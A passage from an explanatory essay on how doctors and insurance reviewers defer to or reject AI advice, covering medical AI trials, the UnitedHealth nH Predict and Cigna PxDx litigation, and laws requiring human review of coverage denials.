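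Their main suggestion for preserving skill, regularly doing the task without the AI, is sensible in either case. A hospital could switch off the polyp detector for some sessions. However, an analysis of 43 clinical trials, reported in Knowable Magazine, concluded that colonoscopies with AI reveal more polyps than those without. Patients in the sessions without AI would therefore give up some protection so that their doctor stays competent. Practising on recorded examinations would avoid this, if it preserves the skill equally well.

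Loss of skill could also distort the trials. If doctors in the comparison group have grown used to an AI and now do worse without it, the AI will seem to help more than it does.

### Good advice that doctors don't use

Other medical trials have found the opposite problem, where doctors fail to benefit from an AI that outperforms them. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, tested 50 doctors, some with access to GPT-4 and the rest with conventional resources. Access to GPT-4 didn't significantly improve the doctors' diagnostic reasoning, even though GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors with conventional resources.

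Some doctors in Goh and colleagues' trial presumably saw a good answer from GPT-4 and rejected it. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* maintains that doctors often do this in favour of their own first impressions. But the doctors in the trial had to write their own questions, and those who wrote poor ones may never have received a good answer. The trial therefore shows that the doctors failed to benefit from the model, which isn't necessarily algorithm aversion.

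The radiology experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues provides clearer evidence on this point because the radiologists received the AI's predictions directly and still gave them too little weight. They also treated the AI as an independent second opinion, although both were reading the same X-ray and could be misled by the same shadow. The formula above also assumes independence, so a doctor who used it with a real AI would need to allow for shared mistakes. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that unless radiologists can learn to avoid these errors, a hospital would usually do better to give each case to either a radiologist or the AI than to both.

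### How AI can help on average and still mislead

AI has done well in real screening programmes. Hernström and colleagues reported in 2025 on MASAI, a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram as usual. In the other, an AI sent most mammograms to one radiologist and the riskiest to two, and marked suspicious areas. AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 with standard reading, and required 44% fewer readings. Some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm, but the result suggests that radiologists who use AI still think for themselves.

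It doesn't contradict Dratsch and colleagues, because the two studies measure different things. Let e be the AI's error rate, g the accuracy a doctor gains from right advice, and l the accuracy she loses from wrong advice. The average effect of the AI on her accuracy is

(1 − e) × g − e × l.

Suppose right advice raises a doctor's accuracy by 5 percentage points and wrong advice lowers it by 50. If the AI is wrong in 3% of cases, her accuracy rises by 3.35 points on average. If it is wrong in 30% of cases, as in the mammogram experiment, her accuracy falls by 11.5 points. Researchers plant many errors because they want to measure the loss from wrong advice and can't wait hundreds of cases for each error. A screening trial measures the net effect of the advice, with the errors an AI makes in practice.

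In a trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists diagnosed lung tissue samples with and without an AI. Of 5,264 diagnoses made with the AI, 477 were right where the same pathologist had been wrong without it. The AI was wrong in 120. Even if all 120 errors had misled the pathologists, the corrections would have outnumbered them about four to one. However, some of the 477 corrections may have come from seeing the same sample twice.

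The trial's figures also imply that 460 of the assisted diagnoses were wrong. The AI was wrong in at most 120 of those cases, so pathologists must have reached a wrong diagnosis at least 340 times despite correct advice. With an AI this accurate, failing to follow correct advice leads to more wrong diagnoses than following wrong advice does.

Even if an AI improves diagnoses on average, a hospital should still worry about doctors deferring to it, because its errors may come all at once. Suppose an AI helps a department make two more correct diagnoses a week for 50 weeks, then breaks after a software update and causes 25 extra mistakes a week for two weeks. Over the year the department is 50 correct diagnoses better off, so the system would look like a success in an annual review. But the department would have been 100 better off if somebody had switched the AI off in time, and the benefit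 to other patients doesn't help those misdiagnosed in those two weeks.

Schlicker and colleagues think hospitals and developers are better able than individual doctors to notice such a failure, because they can see results from many patients. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that organisations plant errors in everyday work to test whether reviewers catch them, much as the researchers did in these trials. A hospital would have to withdraw each planted error before anybody acted on it, and staff might reasonably worry that managers would use the results to punish them.

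Judging first could be useful here even if it doesn't improve a doctor's own decisions. In the example of the doctor who is right 80% of the time, her rate of disagreement with the AI rises from 26% to 44% when the AI's accuracy falls from 90% to 60%. She can't reliably detect that increase from ten recordings. With 24 such doctors, the hospital would have 240 first answers from each block, and an increase that large would be very unlikely to be due to chance.

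## Health insurers' reviewers and the length-of-stay prediction

The doctors in those trials could reject an AI's advice without risking their jobs. Reporters and patients' families allege that staff at UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, risked their jobs by doing so. An employee in that position may follow a prediction she believes is wrong, which isn't automation bias.

### How an insurer decides when to stop paying

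Medicare is the US government's health insurance for people over 65 and some younger people with disabilities. About half of those eligible get it through private insurers, in a program called Medicare Advantage. The government pays the insurer a fixed amount for each member, so an extra day in a nursing facility usually costs the insurer money.

Suppose an 84-year-old woman breaks her hip and moves from the hospital to a skilled nursing facility. Up to a limit, her insurer must pay for her stay for as long as she needs daily skilled nursing or rehabilitation that, in practice, only such a facility can provide. If she recovers enough to manage at home with a therapist visiting twice a week, coverage for the facility ends.

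UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth reviews these stays. It became Home & Community Care in 2024, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. UnitedHealth Group's court filing *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes the process. About 1,500 care coordinators, who are nurses, therapists and other licensed professionals, follow patients through their stays. A coordinator chooses the dates for reviewing each patient's records. She can then approve more days but can't refuse them. If she can't establish that the patient still qualifies, she refers the case to one of about 122 doctors, called medical directors, who decides whether to end coverage.

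Coordinators also see the output of a program called nH Predict. According to the plaintiffs' account in ThinkAdvisor's *UnitedHealth Faces Suit Over AI-Based Medicare Advantage Claim Denials* (2023), the program compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with a database of six million patient records. It estimates how long the patient will stay, how much therapy she will need, and how much help she will need at home.

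An estimate that a patient will stay 15 days becomes a recommendation to stop paying on day 15 only if staff have to keep to it. The main factual dispute is whether they had to.

### Allegations, denials and rulings

In November 2023 the health news outlet STAT reported that UnitedHealth had pressed staff to follow the program. Internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted number of days, and staff who missed it risked discipline, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*.

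The same week, the families of two dead patients sued. One of the patients, Gene Lokken, was 91 and had broken his leg and ankle. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

The *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of doctors, and disciplined and dismissed employees who departed from its predictions. It cites STAT for the target and the punishments, so it isn't independent evidence on those points. UnitedHealth Group denies both in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed on 4 September.

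| Question | Plaintiffs | UnitedHealth | Court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nH Predict decide coverage? | Yes, in place of doctors | No, only doctors refuse coverage, and they don't rely on it | Left for later |
| Did staff have a 1% target? | Yes | Denied | No finding |
| Did staff face punishment for departing from the prediction? | Yes | Denied | No finding |
| Do over 90% of denials fail on appeal? | They believe so | Denied | No finding |

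In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law displaces the state laws they relied on. Two claims survived, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith implied in contracts. Both concern UnitedHealth's statement to members that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would decide their insurance claims.

The contract claim raises a narrower question than whether the reviewers had effective discretion. Coordinators are clinical staff and medical directors are physicians, so UnitedHealth might defeat the claim by showing that they made every decision, even if managers punished reviewers who departed from the prediction.

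In the most useful ruling so far, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents going back to November 2017 on the performance targets, pay and discipline of coordinators and medical directors. UnitedHealth had offered the criteria for judging medical directors and documents showing that their pay didn't depend on how many requests they denied. It argued that the coordinators' targets were irrelevant because coordinators can't deny requests.

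The discipline records may not settle the matter. UnitedHealth Group told the court that managers' notes aren't part of personnel files and that informal reprimands may not appear in those files. If a manager warned a coordinator about her numbers in conversation, there could be no record of the warning in her file.

The court ordered UnitedHealth to produce documents on how nH Predict works and what it was for, but not its source code, rules or data, so the plaintiffs can't rerun the program to test its accuracy. The ruling therefore only partly supports the view of the law firm ArentFox Schiff, which in *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit* takes it as a sign that courts may order insurers to disclose the inner workings of such programs.

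No court has yet decided whether the main allegations are true. The magistrate judge's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask for permission to sue on behalf of all affected members. The two sides can gather evidence until March 2027, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027.

The plaintiffs argue in their *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion for Leave* (2026) that members overpaid for insurance because they didn't get the human review they had paid for. This argument doesn't require them to prove that every refusal was medically wrong, so a trial could end in a large award without anyone establishing how often the predictions were wrong.

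### Following advice that one believes is wrong

Suppose the allegations are true, and a coordinator thinks that the woman with the broken hip needs five days more than the program predicted. By the same reasoning as for written justifications, she will depart from the prediction only if

2q − 1 > c,

where q is her estimate of the probability that the advice is wrong, one right decision is worth 1, and the cost c now includes the risk to her job. Suppose each departure adds two percentage points to her chance of dismissal, and losing her job would matter as much to her as 100 right decisions. Then c is 2. The left side can never be more than 1, so she will follow the prediction even when she is certain that it's wrong.

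The reviewer faces no penalty for following bad advice, because her manager checks how far her decisions are from the prediction and not whether the patient was fit to go home. A report for the Council of Europe warned in 2018 that fear of sanctions could lead people to follow algorithmic recommendations, and bail judges may also follow them to protect themselves.

She defers in effect, but her view of the case isn't biased, so training would help her no more than it would help those judges. It might raise q from 60% to 95%, but then she would only be more certain that she was doing the wrong thing. In time she might stop forming a judgement at all, since it couldn't affect the outcome.

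How much a 1% target restricts her depends on how managers apply it, which is unclear from the published accounts. If it applies to each patient, 1% of a 15-day stay is less than four hours, so she can't add even one day. If it applies to her average over 40 such patients, the predicted total is 600 days and she can exceed it by six. She could then give the woman five extra days, but would have only one left for the other 39 patients unless some of them went home early.

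This target would be unreasonable for an individual coordinator even if the program were right on average. Suppose the 40 patients need 15 days on average, as predicted, but their needs vary with a standard deviation of seven days. The average for a group of 40 would then vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 1.1 days. A coordinator who gave every patient exactly the days they needed would be within 1% of the prediction about one time in nine, and would exceed it by more than 1% about 45% of the time.

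An insurer still has a legitimate reason to monitor coordinators, since the hiring managers and probation officers in earlier sections made worse decisions by departing from good advice. Some coordinators may keep patients in a facility longer than necessary, at the expense of everyone who pays for Medicare. But the insurer could check this by having independent clinicians review a sample of stays that did and didn't follow the prediction.

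### Whether the medical directors are a safeguard

UnitedHealth Group mainly replies that only medical directors refuse coverage, and that they apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict. It says the program is a planning aid, and supports its account with sworn statements from two managers. Planning is a sensible use for a prediction. If the family knows that the woman will probably go home in two weeks, they have time to install a handrail and arrange a carer.

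But the company also accepts that coordinators use the program to help decide when to review a patient, so the prediction could affect coverage even if no medical director looked at it.

Suppose coordinators who feel free to use their judgement refer 100 of 1,000 patients to medical directors, who end coverage for 60. Under pressure to match the prediction, the coordinators refer another 150 patients whose cases are less clear, and the directors end coverage for 45 of them. The number of patients who lose coverage rises from 60 to 105, even though doctors make every decision by the same standard. The company's account of its doctors and the reported pressure on its coordinators could therefore both be true.

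The extra refusals may all be correct, in which case those 45 patients no longer qualified and the coordinators had been too generous. But if directors make some mistakes, sending them more patients who still qualify will produce more wrong refusals. Like the Polish counsellors, the coordinators influence the result before the official decision, so a court that examines only the directors could miss their influence.

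The magistrate judge's order cited a Senate investigation as confirming that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. This fits the plaintiffs' account, but it doesn't show how much of the increase nH Predict caused. UnitedHealth brought in naviHealth's reviewers and nH Predict in the same month, so stricter reviewers alone could have produced the increase. The Senate report also covered other software, as the company points out.

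### What successful appeals can prove

The most quoted figure in the case is a "90% error rate" for nH Predict. The plaintiffs base it on their belief that over 90% of refusals are overturned when patients appeal. They add that only about 0.2% of members appeal, but their source is a study of plans sold under the Affordable Care Act, mostly to people too young for Medicare.

HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that insurers across Medicare Advantage refused 3.2 million prior authorization requests in 2023. Patients appealed about 12% of these refusals and won more than 80% of the appeals.

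Suppose there are 1,000 refusals, and patients appeal 120 and win 96. Nobody has reconsidered the other 880, so the share of refusals that would be overturned on appeal could be anything from about 10% to about 98%. With the plaintiffs' figures, patients would appeal two of every 1,000 refusals, and the range would be from about 0.2% to almost 100%. Bail researchers had the same problem, but they could narrow the range by comparing lenient and strict judges.

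Patients who appeal probably have better cases than those who don't. They may have a doctor willing to write a letter, or a relative who reads the small print. But some of the people with the strongest cases for more care are too ill or confused to appeal, so the direction of the error is uncertain.

A random sample avoids this problem. In 2022 the inspector general of the US health department reported on a sample of refusals from June 2019, just before UnitedHealth began using nH Predict for these members. Reviewers found that 13% of the refused requests for advance approval had met Medicare's coverage rules. The sample covered many kinds of treatment and 15 large insurers, so it can't establish the rate for nursing stays, but it shows how different the result can be when someone other than the patient chooses which refusals to check.

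An appeal may also succeed even if the first reviewer was careful. The facility may have sent better records the second time, or the insurer may have decided that a few days of care would cost less than a dispute.

The share of refusals that were wrong, even if measured perfectly, is different from the program's error rate, which covers all decisions. If the insurer reviewed 1,000 stays, refused 100 and was wrong in 90 of those cases, 90% of refusals would be wrong but only 9% of all decisions, assuming that the approvals were right. Neither figure measures the accuracy of the prediction itself. That would require comparing the predicted stay with the stay each patient needed, including patients whose coverage nobody questioned.

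The appeal figures for nursing stays still justify an investigation. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that federal investigators found insurers reversed about 95% of the nursing stay refusals that were appealed, and 97% of those that naviHealth had processed. An insurer that reverses nearly every refusal on appeal has good reason to review the ones nobody appealed. But the figures aren't limited to cases involving nH Predict, and UnitedHealth has told the court that its coordinators stopped using the program for advance approvals in May 2023.

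Appeals also do little to discourage wrong refusals. If patients appeal 12% of them and win 80% of those appeals, the insurer eventually pays in fewer than one in ten cases. A coordinator's manager who learned about mistakes only from appeals would also never hear about most of them.

### Cigna's doctors and the one-second review

Another insurer, Cigna, faced similar accusations in March 2023, when the news organisation ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors had refused over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A system called PxDx compared the diagnosis on each claim with the treatments that Cigna would cover for it, and doctors could refuse the mismatched claims in batches without opening the patients' files.

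Cigna replied that PxDx was a simple sorting tool, not AI, and that it sped up payment for routine tests. The reviews took place after treatment, so they didn't stop anyone from receiving care, but they could leave patients with the bill.

If the reports are accurate, reviewers at both insurers lacked effective discretion, but for different reasons. UnitedHealth's coordinators knew their patients and could form a view, but allegedly risked punishment for acting on it. Cigna's doctors would have agreed without any threat, because nobody can form a view of a medical file in a second. More time would help Cigna's doctors, but not a UnitedHealth coordinator who already knew that the prediction was wrong.

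A one-second review isn't always harmful. If Cigna never covers a certain test for a certain diagnosis, a doctor who reads the file will usually reach the same decision as the computer. Her signature then adds nothing, and to be honest with the patient, Cigna would have to say that a computer had applied a rule. But a doctor who spends one second on a case has no chance to notice an incorrect diagnosis code, and that kind of input error justifies an override.

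The claims against Cigna remain allegations too. Hoff (2026) reported in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* that Cigna members asked a federal court in California on 30 October 2026 to let them sue on behalf of three million people. Humana faces a class action over its own use of nH Predict.

### Laws that require a reviewer

Federal rules that took effect in 2024 require Medicare Advantage insurers to consider each patient's medical history, her doctor's recommendations and the clinical notes. A doctor or other suitable professional must review a refusal on medical grounds before the insurer issues it. In February 2024 guidance on a case much like this one, the agency that runs Medicare said an insurer may use software to predict how long a patient will stay, but can't end coverage on the prediction alone. The insurer must first reassess her and find that she no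 longer qualifies.

This gives a coordinator a strong reason to depart from the prediction, since a patient who still needs daily skilled care is legally entitled to it. But the rule, which restricts the grounds for refusing coverage, doesn't restrict the grounds for dismissing a coordinator. UnitedHealth's process, as the company describes it, seems to satisfy the rule whether or not coordinators have a 1% target.

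California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, similarly forbids insurers to let software refuse care on medical grounds, which only a doctor or another qualified professional may do. It also forbids them to base a decision solely on data about groups of people. The law requires a human reviewer but doesn't protect that reviewer from her employer. It probably wouldn't have helped Lokken even if he had lived in California, because federal law overrides most state regulation of Medicare Advantage.

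Other states followed in 2025. Maryland adopted limits like California's and made insurers report whether they had used AI in refusals. Texas went further and banned automated systems from making even part of the decision to refuse coverage, though an insurer could argue that a program that only suggests review dates doesn't do that.

An Arizona law that took effect in July 2026 requires a medical director who refuses a claim to use independent medical judgement and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. This comes closer to protecting her, because she can tell a manager that the law forbids her to copy the program's answer. But the law doesn't forbid the manager to punish her for obeying it, and it doesn't protect a coordinator who wants to approve more days.

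The federal government has done less. In 2024 the Medicare agency proposed requiring insurers to use AI in ways that are fair to different groups of patients, but it left this requirement out of the final rule in April 2025. In January 2026 it began a trial in six states in which private companies use AI to screen requests for certain treatments under traditional Medicare. Only a clinician may refuse a request, but the companies earn a share of the money that refusals save. The agency adjusts their pay for the quality of their work, which may reduce the incentive to refuse too many requests.

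An older federal rule protects reviewers at most employer health plans and at insurers that sell to individuals. These employers may not base hiring, pay, promotion or dismissal on how likely a reviewer is to support denying coverage. The rule does not apply to Medicare Advantage, where the complaint is that reviewers are punished, though it does cover much of Cigna's business, where the complaint is about how fast reviewers decide.

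Extending the rule to Medicare Advantage would help, but an insurer could argue that a 1% target doesn't reward refusals, because it also counts stays that are too short. A more effective rule would bar insurers from judging reviewers by how closely they follow a prediction. Insurers could still discipline a coordinator for approving days a patient clearly didn't need, as long as they also checked the patients she had sent home on time.
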